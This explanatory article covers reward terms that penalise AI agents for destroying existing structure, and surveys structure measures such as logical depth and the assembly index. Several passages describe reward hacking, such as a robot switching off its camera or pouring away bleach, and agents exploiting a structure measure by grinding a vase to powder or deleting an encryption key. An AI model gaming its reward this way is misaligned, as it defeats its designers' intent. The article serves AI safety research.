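# Reward terms that encourage AI agents to preserve complex structures in their environment

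## The side-effect problem and the forms a preservation reward can take

A preservation term is a part of an AI agent's reward that penalises the loss of existing structure. Researchers in AI safety consider such terms as one remedy for side effects, which are changes an agent causes that its task did not require. For example, a cleaning robot might tip over a lamp, or a program told to remove a virus might delete unrelated files. Other remedies penalise change in general, or the loss of future options. A preservation term uses a structure measure, a function M that assigns a number to how much organised structure a state of the world, or an object in it, contains. If M gives a library a high score and a heap of ash a low one, then even without any instruction about libraries, an agent that loses reward when M drops will tend to leave the library standing.

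The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or a robot) learns how to behave from rewards. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions the agent can take, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each time step the agent observes the state, takes an action and receives a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

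Treating the reward as the agent's goal is a simplification. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, adopt it but warn that it can mislead, because reward in training may be better understood as reinforcing whatever computation led to it. Results about optimal policies describe a perfect optimiser of the reward, so a trained system may behave differently.

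### The vase, and why a list of harms falls short

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably take the faster route and knock the vase over. Even a tiny gain on the task can be enough, because the reward function puts no value on anything else in the room.

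The designer can penalise breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every such disruption in advance. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain the difficulty by splitting the ideal reward into two parts. The first concerns the task, and designers can mostly anticipate it because they built the agent for that task. The second concerns how the agent should treat its environment whatever the task, and must cover everything else that could go wrong. They connect this to the frame problem, the old AI problem of how to state what an action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes.

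Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, defined a side effect on the podcast AXRP (2021) as an impact that is unnecessary for achieving the agent's objective. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares breaking a vase while crossing a room with breaking eggs to make an omelette. Both are irreversible, but only the broken vase is a side effect, because the agent can cross the room without breaking the vase but can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A useful remedy has to prevent unnecessary damage while allowing the damage a task requires.

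Side effects also differ from reward hacking, in which an agent scores high on the stated reward in a way that defeats its purpose. The robot that breaks the vase still completes its task of moving the box. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess is reward hacking if it switches off its camera instead of cleaning. Adding M to the reward to prevent side effects creates a new opportunity for reward hacking, because an agent can then score high on M in a way that defeats M's purpose.

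### Impact regularisers

An impact regulariser is a penalty added to the task reward that grows with how much the agent changes the world. Lindner and colleagues give a general formula that covers most proposals:

R(sₜ) = R_spec(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, bₜ)

Here sₜ is the actual state at time t and R_spec is the reward the designer specified. The baseline bₜ is the comparison state, such as the starting state or the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between sₜ and bₜ as a number. The weight λ ≥ 0 is the penalty per unit of deviation, measured in units of task reward.

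This weight lets the same penalty spare the vase and allow the omelette. Walking around the vase takes only a little extra time, so a modest penalty is enough to deter the shortcut, while the large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs. Finding a suitable λ is harder than this example suggests. Designers often start with a high value and lower it until the agent does its job, but Lindner and colleagues point out that lowering it in fixed steps can skip from a value at which the agent does nothing to one at which it behaves unsafely. λ also has to convert units. A structure measure might be in bits or computing steps, and nothing determines in advance how many bits of the vase's structure are worth one second saved.

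Amodei and colleagues already saw problems with both the baseline and the deviation measure. An agent penalised for any distance from the starting state has a reason to resist all change, including natural processes and the actions of other people. Comparing the actual state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had stood still removes that problem, but standing still is not always passive, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The distance between states also depends on how the designer describes them, so an environment with a spinning fan may count as constant or as constantly changing.

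Their paper listed four other approaches as well:

- Train the regulariser over many tasks, on the grounds that a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.
- Penalise the agent's influence, so that it does not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics in the first place. The known measures of influence fit this purpose badly: a button that cuts power to a million houses counts as a single bit, and an agent might smash a vase to rid itself of the option of smashing it later.
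- Have the agent model the interests of everyone affected, since a side effect that everyone likes needs no penalty.
- Leave the agent uncertain about its reward, with a prior belief that random changes are more likely to be bad than good.

In 2016 these proposals were sketches. The paper suggested an experiment in a toy room, where an agent would move a block with vases in the way.

### Four ways to write a preservation term

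A structure measure can enter the reward in several ways. M(now) is the measured structure in the agent's current state, and M(next) is the measured structure one step later. Each term below is weighted by λ.

- **Level:** add M(now) at every step.
- **Growth:** add max(0, M(next) − M(now)), which pays for each increase.
- **Loss of the total:** subtract max(0, M(baseline) − M(now)), which charges for a shortfall against the baseline and pays nothing for a surplus.
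- **Loss by object:** compute the same shortfall for each object separately and subtract the sum.

The two loss terms are impact regularisers as defined by the formula above, with M as the deviation measure. The level term has no baseline.

A made-up example shows how much they differ. A room holds a vase and a shelf of sorted files, each of which M scores at 10. If the robot stands still, both stay unchanged, so the baseline total is 20. The robot can carry its box around both objects. It can squeeze past the shelf and disorder some of the files, which lowers their score to 6. Or it can walk through the vase and arrange the shards into a mosaic that M scores at 15. Suppose the task reward is the same in all three cases and λ is 1.

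| Action | M(now) after the action | Level | Growth | Loss of the total | Loss by object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go around | 10 + 10 = 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disorder the files | 10 + 6 = 16 | 16 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Turn the vase into a mosaic | 0 + 10 + 15 = 25 | 25 | 5 | 0 | −10 |

The level term ranks the mosaic first, then going around, then disordering the files. The growth term also ranks the mosaic first but ties the other two, because neither creates anything. Under the loss of the total, going around and making the mosaic tie for first, because the mosaic's 15 points of new structure more than offset the 10 points lost with the vase. Only the loss by object ranks the mosaic last.

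*How to Pick Strawberries Safely* (Buckley, O'Hare and Collier, 2022) tested the level term by rewarding an agent in a base-building video game for the visual complexity of the screen, as estimated by a neural network. The agent did markedly better than one rewarded only for survival. Buckley and colleagues hoped that such a reward would also lead agents to respect the structure already around them. However, the game favors this reward because players win by building more, and they concede that the measure is limited to domains where structure correlates with success. The agent's performance in the game is not evidence that it would leave a vase intact if a mosaic made from the shards would score higher.

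The loss terms give the agent no reason to build, but they leave it free to improve things. A penalty on all change, upward or downward, discourages improvements too. Alexander Turner, who blogs as TurnTrout, observed that a symmetric distance penalizes an agent as much for saving a vase as for breaking one. An agent rewarded for rescuing the vase may break it afterwards to return to the baseline. With max(0, ·) in the formula, a rescued vase counts as a surplus and incurs no penalty.

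A penalty on the total still lets an agent replace one structure with another. Krakovna and colleagues found the same weakness in empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings. If one reachable state disappears and another takes its place, the total may stay the same, in which case the agent is not penalized for what it destroyed.

Counting object by object closes that gap, but someone has to specify what the objects are. Turner proposes one such method, whitelisting, in the same post. The agent keeps a running estimate of what each object around it is, and is penalized whenever its actions shift that estimate, unless the change is on a short list of permitted ones. He tested it in 100 small grid worlds with objects in the way. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 objects, while the whitelisting agent broke none at reasonable levels of sensor noise.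 But an agent that comes to see a floor as a collection of tiles may no longer count pulling up the tiles as a change to an object. Whitelisting also wouldn't penalize passing a strong magnet over a hard drive, since the drive remains a drive. M could in principle register the lost data, provided it measures the drive's contents.

### How discounting can cancel the term

The growth term has another defect that appears only over many steps. It rewards gains but does not penalize losses, so an agent can scatter the files, sort them again and collect 10 points each time. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote an early real case in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and the agent drove in circles with a radius of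 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

The obvious fix is to penalize decreases too. Slides from Brown University (2024) give a check for the case without discounting: the added rewards must sum to zero around any loop that returns to the same state. A reward of M(next) − M(now) passes, since scattering the files subtracts 10 and sorting them adds 10.

With discounting, the well-known version of this repair is γM(next) − M(now), but it has no effect as a preservation term because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this for any function M of the state, called a potential, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). They were studying reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards so that an agent learns faster, and wanted to know which extra rewards don't change the optimal policy.

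The reason is a cancellation. Write M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on for the structure at successive steps. The discounted sum of the added rewards is

(γM₁ − M₀) + γ(γM₂ − M₁) + γ²(γM₃ − M₂) + … = −M₀

The terms γM₁, γ²M₂ and so on each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. As long as M stays bounded, only the term for the initial structure remains, and the agent cannot change it.

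Suppose γ = 0.9 in the room with the vase and the files. If the robot leaves everything alone, M stays at 20 and the term gives 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2 at every step, for a discounted total of −20. If the robot smashes the vase at the first step and makes no mosaic, it receives 0.9 × 10 − 20 = −11 at that step and 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 at every later step, which also gives a discounted total of −20. The smaller penalties after the vase breaks exactly offset the larger penalty for breaking it. A larger λ does not help because it multiplies both totals by the same factor.

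In an episode of fixed length, the sum stops after T steps and leaves a remainder γᵀM_T, where M_T is the structure standing at the end. In reward shaping, designers usually remove this remainder by setting the potential to zero in the final state. If they don't, the remainder gives some protection, but only to what remains at the end, so the agent can freely destroy and rebuild structures before then.

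Leaving out the γ changes the result. The plain difference M(next) − M(now), summed with discounting, comes to

−M₀ + (1 − γ) × (M₁ + γM₂ + γ²M₃ + …)

Apart from the constant, this is the level term with its weight cut to 1 − γ, which is a tenth when γ = 0.9 and a hundredth when γ = 0.99. The agent now loses 10 points in total for smashing the vase, whereas under the full level term it would lose 10 points at every step, or 100 altogether at γ = 0.9. The penalty for temporary destruction becomes very small. With γ = 0.99, an agent that destroys the vase and produces something with the same score five steps later loses about half a point. Because this is still a level term, the mosaic still scores higher than the careful route.

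Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward of this kind may change which policy is optimal. That is a risk when shaping is meant to leave the optimal policy unchanged. But a preservation term is useful only if it changes that policy, so its designer needs a form that the original theorem does not cover.

### Where the positions part

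Whatever form the reward takes, its designer must still decide what M should stand for and whether structure is the right thing to protect. Some writers value complex structure for its own sake, or for the long history needed to produce it. Others want the agent to preserve options, meaning the states it could still reach or the goals it could still achieve. Turner and colleagues start from a definition of this second kind, in which a side effect is negative if it reduces the value achievable under the true reward, which the agent does not know. On that view, a library matters if losing it would reduce this achievable value. A third group treats the present arrangement of the world as evidence of what people want. If the vase is on a table, they want the agent to infer that somebody put it there on purpose.

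Someone also has to decide which side effects count. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system running a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. The system may choose a reaction that produces a little waste, nearly all of it toxic, over one that produces more waste that is harmless, and no value of λ fixes that. The measure could include a judgement about which changes are harmful, but TurnTrout, in a separate post on impact measures, objected that a robust measure able to tell good changes from bad would already solve the whole alignment problem, since the agent could simply maximise it. A structure measure is appealing because it requires less judgement than that, though it may require too little.

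Any M must also remain a useful measure when an agent optimises it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al.) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for using bleach, because using more bleach usually means cleaning more floors, and that pours the bleach down the drain. Old and intricate things may well score high on M today, but an agent rewarded for M will look for whatever scores high with the least effort, and how easily it finds something depends on exactly what M counts.

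## How accumulated structure is measured

A structure measure M has to put a number on anything an agent might damage. Computer scientists, physicists and chemists have proposed many candidates, mostly for purposes other than AI safety, and the candidates disagree even about simple objects. Four strings of a million bits each bring out the differences:

- a million zeros
- a million random bits, from coin tosses
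- the first million binary digits of π
- 500,000 letters from the genome of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with one of the smallest known genomes (DNA has four letters, so each letter takes two bits)

A reward term for preserving structure needs a measure, M, that gives a high score to a genome and low scores to a string of zeros and a sequence of coin tosses. The last two score low because anyone could replace them in a moment. The digits of π are harder to place because they look random, but a short formula determines them all.

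### Why entropy and Kolmogorov complexity fail

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a source emits symbol x with probability p(x), its entropy is the sum of p(x) · log₂(1/p(x)) over all symbols, in bits per symbol. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) explains that entropy is zero when the outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Entropy is defined for a source, not a single object, so each string has to be assigned a source. The simplest choice draws every symbol independently, with the frequencies found in the string. The zeros then score 0, and the coin tosses and π both score about 1,000,000 bits. About 32% of the bacterium's letters are G or C, which lowers its entropy to roughly 1.9 bits per letter, or 950,000 bits in total, so it scores below the coin tosses and π.

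Reversing the sign ranks the zeros highest instead. Free energy, which physicists use to measure a system's capacity for irreversible change, is no better a measure of structure. Charles Bennett of IBM Research notes in *Complexity in the Universe* (1994) that a human body has less free energy than a vat of nitroglycerine.

Kolmogorov complexity applies to single objects. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs the object:

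K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}

U is a fixed universal computer and |p| is the length of program p in bits. Switching to another universal computer changes K by at most a constant, because either machine can simulate the other with a program of fixed length. A program for the zeros needs a loop and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits. A program of a few hundred characters can compute π, so its K is at most a few thousand bits. The coin tosses almost certainly need about a million bits, since fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. The genome needs at most about 950,000 bits, but nobody knows its exact K.

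Random strings again score highest, so an agent with K as its M could gain some 50,000 points by overwriting the genome with random bits. *Effective Complexity* (Müller, Szkoła and Ay, 2024) concludes from the high score of random strings that K is not really a complexity measure. *Organized Complexity* (Delahaye and Vidal, 2016) explains that K is a poor measure of value because a program that needs a random string would work just as well with any other random string. Even the bits of a genome partly reflect chance. Bennett calls these chance outcomes "frozen accidents", evolutionary choices that could just as well have gone the other way, and argues that the information content of an organised object reflects this leftover randomness and not its organisation.

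K is also not computable. If it were, a short program could go through all strings in order and print the first one with K above a million bits. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can produce. The contradiction is a computer version of Berry's paradox about "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", a phrase that describes the number in fewer than twenty. Compressing a string still gives an upper bound, since K is at most the length of the compressed file plus the length of the decompressor, but no general method can show that a string has no shorter description.

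Bennett considered a fix that counts only the bits that distant parts of an object share. He estimated that two cells from opposite ends of an animal have at least a hundred million bits in common because they share a genome. Two halves of a coin-toss string share nothing, and distant parts of a crystal share only a few bits. But he rejected this measure because quick, trivial processes can also produce a lot of shared information. Pulverising a piece of glass with a hammer, for example, creates fragments with matching fracture surfaces, so two spoonfuls of the powder share a great deal of information. A robot that rewarded itself by this measure would therefore have a reason to grind the vase to powder.

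### Separating the regularities from the accidents

Gell-Mann and Lloyd define effective complexity as the length of a highly compressed description of an object's regularities, rather than of the whole object. The usual formal version describes an object x in two parts. The first part describes an ensemble E, a set of possible objects with probabilities, of which x is a typical member. The second picks x out of the ensemble and takes about H(E) bits, the ensemble's entropy. The effective complexity is the smallest K(E) among the ensembles for which K(E) + H(E) is close to K(x), the length of the shortest description of x.

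For the coin tosses, the ensemble is all strings of a million bits. Describing it takes about 20 bits, and the other million bits count as random. The string of zeros also scores about 20 bits, because its ensemble needs only one member. π scores at most a few thousand bits, again with an ensemble of one. For the genome, a natural ensemble would be all the sequences that would make an equally viable bacterium. Describing that ensemble would require specifying what such a bacterium needs, which nobody has done. Müller and colleagues prove that incompressible strings always have low effective complexity, and that some strings have effective complexity close to their full length.

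Sophistication, which the computer scientist Moshe Koppel introduced in the 1980s, takes the same approach with plain sets. The sophistication of x is the smallest K(S) among finite sets S that contain x and satisfy K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c, where c is a small number of extra bits allowed. The four strings get about the same scores as before.

The philosopher James McAllister objected that effective complexity has no unique value, since an object does not have a unique set of relevant regularities. *Effective Complexity: In Which Sense Is It Informative?* (2020) replies to him. In the case of the genome, a biochemist may count only what affects how the proteins work and treat the rest as noise, while someone tracing the bacterium's ancestry wants the accidents that the biochemist discarded. A designer can fix the context in advance to get a single number, but then the designer's judgement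 about what matters determines much of what M was supposed to determine. Sophistication uses a formula to make the choice, though not entirely, because for some strings a small change in c changes the result greatly.

Both measures have a less obvious weakness. Suppose simple physical laws, acting on a simple starting state with some random events, produced an object after t steps. The set of everything these laws typically produce after t steps is itself an ensemble, and describing it requires little more than the laws, the starting state and t. The object may therefore have very low effective complexity, however intricate it looks. This applies to the genome too if it is a typical product of physics and random events. The description is short only because its length doesn't reflect how long the laws take to run.

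### Logical depth

Bennett's logical depth counts that running time. It is the running time of the fastest program that outputs an object and is nearly as short as the shortest one:

D(x, s) = min{time(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + s}

The significance parameter s is the maximum number of bits by which a program may be longer than the shortest one that outputs x. This limit is based on Occam's razor. A program that outputs x is like a hypothesis about how x came about, and every unnecessary bit is an ad hoc assumption. The shortest program is therefore the most plausible history of x, and its running time is the number of steps in that history.

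*Algorithmic statistics* (2016), a survey of the field, traces how Bennett refined the definition. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), he calls an object d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that computes it in fewer than d steps can be compressed by at least s bits. Antunes, Souto and Vitanyi (2017) describe the same idea as the minimum time in which a program that can't be compressed by s bits can compute the object. With s = 20, producing a deep object quickly would take about as much luck as getting 20 heads in a row, or one chance in a million.

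The zeros are shallow because a short loop prints them in about a million steps. The coin tosses are also shallow because their shortest program contains the string and copies it out, which also takes about a million steps. Depth is therefore low for both repetition and noise, though never less than the time it takes to write the output.

π is a common illustration of depth, and Bennett himself used its second million digits. He said only that they might be deep, and that this remained unproven. Fast algorithms make the case weaker. A simple textbook method takes time proportional to the square of the number of digits, or about 10¹² steps for a million of them. The best known methods need time proportional to n multiplied by a small power of log n. With n at a million and the cube of the logarithm, that comes to roughly 10¹⁰ elementary steps, which an ordinary computer finishes in about a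 second. That is thousands of times the floor, but tiny next to the history of a bacterium, and the second million digits cost only about twice as much as the first.

The example also shows how s affects the depth. The shortest program for π probably uses a simple, slow formula, while a faster one might be a thousand bits longer. At s = 20, only the slow program would qualify, and the depth could be as high as 10¹². At s = 2,000, the fast program also qualifies, and the depth falls a hundredfold. Both figures are upper bounds, since someone may still find a method that is both shorter and faster.

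The genome's depth is plausible but unproven. A program that lists the genome's letters runs in about a million steps. The genome is deep only if a much slower program, such as one that simulates the bacterium's evolution and takes the accidents as input, is more than s bits shorter than the listing program. Nobody has written such a program, and ordinary compression saves only a few percent. Bennett expects depth because living things, like fossils, contain evidence of a long evolution and would be very unlikely without one. He shows that deep strings exist by giving an algorithm that defines one, but running it would take time doubly exponential in the string's length.

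Logical depth is a property of an object's present state, although it is also evidence about the object's past. A perfect forgery would be exactly as deep as the original. Age alone does not make an object deep. An old rock contains isotopes that reveal its age, but it is shallow if a computer can reproduce the ageing quickly. Thermodynamic depth, a rival measure, depends on the object's actual history and would be high for the same rock.

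Computing D requires a complete digital description of the object, and someone has to decide how detailed that description should be. According to Bennett, it should be longer than the programs with which one simple computer simulates another, typically a few thousand bits. If a robot records a vase as only a label and three coordinates, the record is too short to have meaningful depth.

### The slow growth law

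Depth is especially interesting for a preservation term because of the slow growth law. Under this law, a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability.

To sketch the proof, suppose a short program f turns x into y in t steps, and let p be any program that outputs x in fewer than d steps. Running p and then f outputs y in fewer than d + t steps. Suppose also that y is so deep that every program that outputs it this fast is compressible by s + |f| bits, plus a small constant. The combined program is then compressible by that amount. At most about |f| of those bits can come from f, so p must be compressible by about s bits. This holds for every such p, so x was already d-deep, and f added at most t steps of depth.

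The chance that a random process produces a deep object halves with each extra bit of significance. Bennett's version of the law also allows some slack in running time, because one machine may need t² steps for what another does in t. *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) gives a more direct proof than earlier ones for infinite sequences.

The law makes lost depth hard to replace. An agent that burns a unique book cannot quickly turn the ash into anything equally deep. The law also means that an agent gains little reward from repeatedly scattering files and sorting them again. Sorting is fast, so the sorted files can't be much deeper than the scattered ones.

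The law doesn't limit how fast structure can be destroyed. Overwriting the genome with zeros takes a million steps, well under a second on any computer. Damage may also go undetected for a long time. Bennett points out that noise at first barely changes an object's depth and only lowers the significance, and that a small fragment can contain evidence of the whole system's history. With s fixed at 20, the penalty could stay near zero while an agent destroys most of a manuscript, then rise to nearly its full value when the remaining evidence drops below 20 bits.

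Copies also add little depth. One bacterium in a flask of sterile nutrient adds a great deal of depth, but the billions that grow from it add almost none. A penalty for lost depth in the whole flask would therefore apply mainly when the last copy is lost. Bennett (2013), in *Computation and Civilization*, considers this an advantage when he proposes depth as a measure of good, an idea discussed in its own section below. The loss-by-object term would instead apply the full penalty for each copy lost. Bennett's notion of relative depth offers a way to avoid this. An object is deep relative to its surroundings if every near-shortest program for computing it *from those surroundings* is slow. A unique book may be deep in this sense, but it becomes shallow if a second copy is placed on the next shelf.

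Measuring objects one at a time also misses depth that exists only in their combination. For example, a deep text can be encrypted by combining it bit by bit with a random key of the same length, so that the result has a 1 wherever the two differ. The key and the encrypted text are each random, and therefore shallow. Together they are deep, because anyone can quickly recover the original from the pair. An agent penalized for each object separately would lose no reward by deleting the key, even though this would make the text permanently unrecoverable.

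Measuring the whole scene avoids that problem but makes the loss of any single thing harder to detect. After Bennett's lecture, the physicist Seth Lloyd asked whether a beer-can tab is as complex as the civilisation that made it. Bennett said it depends partly on the reference computer. On a machine that runs many processes at once, as the world does, likely by-products of a beer-making civilisation add no depth to the total. *Natural Complexity, Computational Complexity and Depth* (2011) develops a parallel version of depth for physical systems, defined as the parallel time needed to sample their states or histories. This version is closer to how nature works but detects single losses poorly. Suppose a city's history takes 10¹² steps to simulate and one unique manuscript would take 10⁹ steps alone. In parallel, the manuscript's steps run alongside the rest, so losing it may not change the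 total. Even in series, losing it lowers the total by at most 0.1%.

### What can be computed about depth

Like K, depth is not computable. Bennett's 2012 essay explains that one can prove a deep object is deep with exponential effort, but cannot prove a shallow object is shallow, since a string that looks like noise might be the output of a short program that takes a very long time to halt. Estimates of depth therefore tend to be too low for objects that people do not yet understand. For example, an agent that treats every apparently random file as worthless would delete encrypted archives.

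Limiting running time makes part of the problem computable. A finite search can find the shortest program that outputs x within w steps by running every program no longer than the plain listing of x for w steps each. The length of that shortest program can only fall or stay the same as w grows. For a deep object, it stays high over a long range of time limits and then drops. Depth itself can't be computed this way because the search doesn't show whether a larger w would bring a further drop. Even for a fixed w, the search is impractical for a million-bit string, since there are about 2 to the power of a million programs to try.

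*From Grind to Grasp*, by Peter Sunehag of Google DeepMind (2026), builds a theory on this trade-off between work and length of description, and tracks what happens when a system keeps the products of earlier work. Hashlife, a program for simulating a grid of cells, stores blocks it has already computed together with their futures, and looks them up when they recur. An output that was deep from a bare starting state can become shallow from a state that includes such a store. Deleting the store leaves every past output intact, but related outputs again take a lot of work to compute. This is a reason for M to measure the work that future tasks require, since measuring each output on its own would miss the loss. Sunehag's framework doesn't make depth computable in general.

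Other researchers define more manageable versions of depth by restricting the setting. *Feasible Depth* replaces the universal computer with weaker machines, using finite-state machines, which have a fixed amount of memory, in one version and programs that run in polynomial time in another. Random and trivial sequences remain shallow in both, and a slow growth law still holds, but the results apply to infinite sequences, not finite files. *Information Physics of Intelligence* (Xu and Li, 2025) uses "derivation depth", roughly the work of deriving a state from stored premises, within a logic restricted to finite structures. Truth in that logic is decidable, and a program can trace any state back to its starting facts. However, someone must first express the object in the logic and specify which states can lead to which others, which would be hard to do for a room full of unfamiliar objects.

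The most practical shortcut is to compress a file and time its decompression. *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015) credits this approach to Hector Zenil and Jean-Paul Delahaye. It uses the compressed file as a stand-in for the shortest program. The method needs only a digital file, and the designer chooses the file format and the compressor. However, a common compressor such as gzip exploits only repeated passages and unequal symbol frequencies. It cannot detect that a string contains the digits of π, so it stores them almost verbatim, as it does the coin tosses, and it saves very little on the genome. All three then decompress in nearly the same short time, which reflects the decompressor's speed rather than the objects' history.

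Zenil and others developed an alternative that avoids compression. It runs huge numbers of very small Turing machines and records what each one prints. A string that many machines print counts as simple, and the number of steps taken by the smallest machine that prints it is used to estimate its depth. About 27 trillion machines have five internal states and two symbols, but together they cover only strings of around a dozen bits. Longer objects have to be cut into blocks, so the method misses any history that shows only across the whole object.

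### Compressing a blurred picture

In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014), the physicist Sean Carroll, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and Lauren Ouellette looked for a different measure, one that is low when coffee and cream are separate, high while they swirl together, and low again once they have mixed. Their model, the coffee automaton, is a square grid that starts with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. At each step, the program picks a neighbouring pair of unlike particles at random and swaps them.

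"Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems: The Coffee Automaton" measures complexity in a grid simulation of cream mixing into coffee. The grid is blurred by averaging over small blocks, and the averages are sorted into a few levels, such as mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream. The result is compressed with gzip, and the file size is an estimate of what the paper calls apparent complexity. The compressed size of the unblurred grid is an estimate of entropy. As the liquids mixed, entropy rose and levelled off, while apparent complexity rose and then fell. The peak value of apparent complexity was roughly proportional to the width of the cup.

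They also studied a version in which cream particles wander independently and can share a cell. They proved that apparent complexity never becomes large in this version, because the cream spreads evenly along each row and a few numbers describe the whole picture. At first the simulation showed complexity rising and falling anyway, but this was an artifact of rounding in the measuring procedure. Blocks near the border between two levels flickered from one to the other, which made the image harder to compress and so raised the measured complexity. When the researchers smoothed out small deviations within each row, the rise and fall disappeared for the independent particles and remained for the interacting ones.

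Blurring roughly discards accidental details, which is also the aim of effective complexity. Aaronson had earlier proposed "complextropy", which counts the bits in the smallest program that *efficiently* generates a distribution in which x looks typical. Requiring efficiency rules out the short but slow description that made effective complexity very low for the products of simple laws. Aaronson's *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* leaves as an open problem whether the coarse-grained and efficient-program versions are related for systems to which both apply.

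Scoring the blurred picture takes little compute and, apart from rounding effects, gives low scores to noise and repetition. But the result depends on the block size. If each of the four strings fills a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells and the blocks are 20 by 20, the coin tosses and π turn into an even grey, and the genome does too, or very nearly, so the measure can barely distinguish it from noise. The measure also depends only on how the scene looks now, so half-stirred coffee can outscore a shelf of closed books. The neural-network score that Buckley and colleagues used for screenshots likewise depends on what is visible in the image.

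### The assembly index

The assembly index, a measure used in chemistry, is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build an object from basic parts, when anything already built can be reused without repeating its steps. The word BANANA can be built in four steps by joining N and A to make NA, two copies of NA to make NANA, B and A to make BA, and then BA and NANA. Adding one letter at a time would take five steps. For molecules, the basic parts are usually chemical bonds. In *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry*, Marshall, Mathis and colleagues (2021) estimated the index from laboratory measurements. In their tests, only samples from living things or their products contained molecules with an index above about 15.

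The million zeros need at most about 25 joins, because each join can double the length. The coin tosses, π and the genome each need tens of thousands. The index therefore fails on noise in the same way as K. It counts the steps in a shortest possible route, which may not be how the object actually formed.

Its defenders answer with copy numbers. A long random molecule may turn up once by chance, they argue, but finding many identical copies suggests a process that selects and reproduces it. Sharma, Czégel and colleagues (2023), in *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution*, combine the two quantities for a collection of objects:

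A = Σ exp(aᵢ) · (nᵢ − 1) / N

Here aᵢ is the assembly index of object type i, nᵢ is the number of copies, and N is the total number of objects. A type that exists in one copy contributes nothing, since nᵢ − 1 is then zero. This suits the search for signs of life, because a single odd molecule is weak evidence. As a preservation term, A would be almost the reverse of what is wanted, because destroying one of two copies of a manuscript lowers it but destroying the last copy does not.

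Critics also dispute whether the index measures anything that compression doesn't. Abrahão, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2024) argue that it is in effect a Lempel–Ziv compression scheme, which shortens files by pointing back to repeated passages, and that existing compression measures separate living from non-living samples just as well. Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues (2024), who include the theory's developers, reply that the index and the standard algorithms solve different problems and can rank the same strings differently. Both claims can be true, since two methods that exploit repetition may still rank particular strings differently. The dispute does little to settle whether the index suits a preservation term, because neither side claims that the index alone gives random strings a low score.

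To calculate the index, an investigator chooses a list of basic parts and a rule for joining them. Exact computation is possible in principle, but the known methods become very slow as objects grow, so in practice investigators approximate the index for large objects.

### The measures against four tests

In the last column of the table, the unique object turns into random debris of the same size.

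| Measure | Low for noise | Low for repetition | Computable | Sensitive to the loss of one unique object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | No | Yes | Yes, once someone chooses the source | No, it tends to rise |
| Kolmogorov complexity | No | Yes | No, only upper bounds | No, it tends to rise |
| Shared information between distant parts | Yes | Yes | No, only estimates | Unreliable, since smashing glass raises it |
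| Effective complexity, sophistication | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the object's regularities count and have no short, slow description |
| Logical depth | Yes | Yes | No | Yes for a deep object measured alone, often barely for a whole scene |
| Decompression time | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Weakly, since gzip treats a genome much like noise |
| Compressed size of a blurred picture | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the object shows up at the chosen resolution |
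| Assembly index | No | Yes | Yes, but slow for large objects | No, and the copy-weighted total ignores single copies |

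## The case for rewarding structure for its own sake

Measuring the structure of a library or a forest doesn't give a designer a reason to protect it. One possible reason is that complex structure is valuable in itself, whether or not anybody cares about it. Vidal and Delahaye base an ethics on this idea in *Universal Ethics*. They want principles that a robot, a program or an extraterrestrial could apply as well as a person could, and that could assign value to any physical object. They point out that an ethics concerned only with humans provides no basis for judging whether it would be wrong to wipe out the life on a newly discovered planet. Their ethics covers this case because it values organised complexity wherever it occurs. They measure that complexity by logical depth, which is roughly the time the shortest program that produces a description of an object takes to run.

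### The cost of rebuilding

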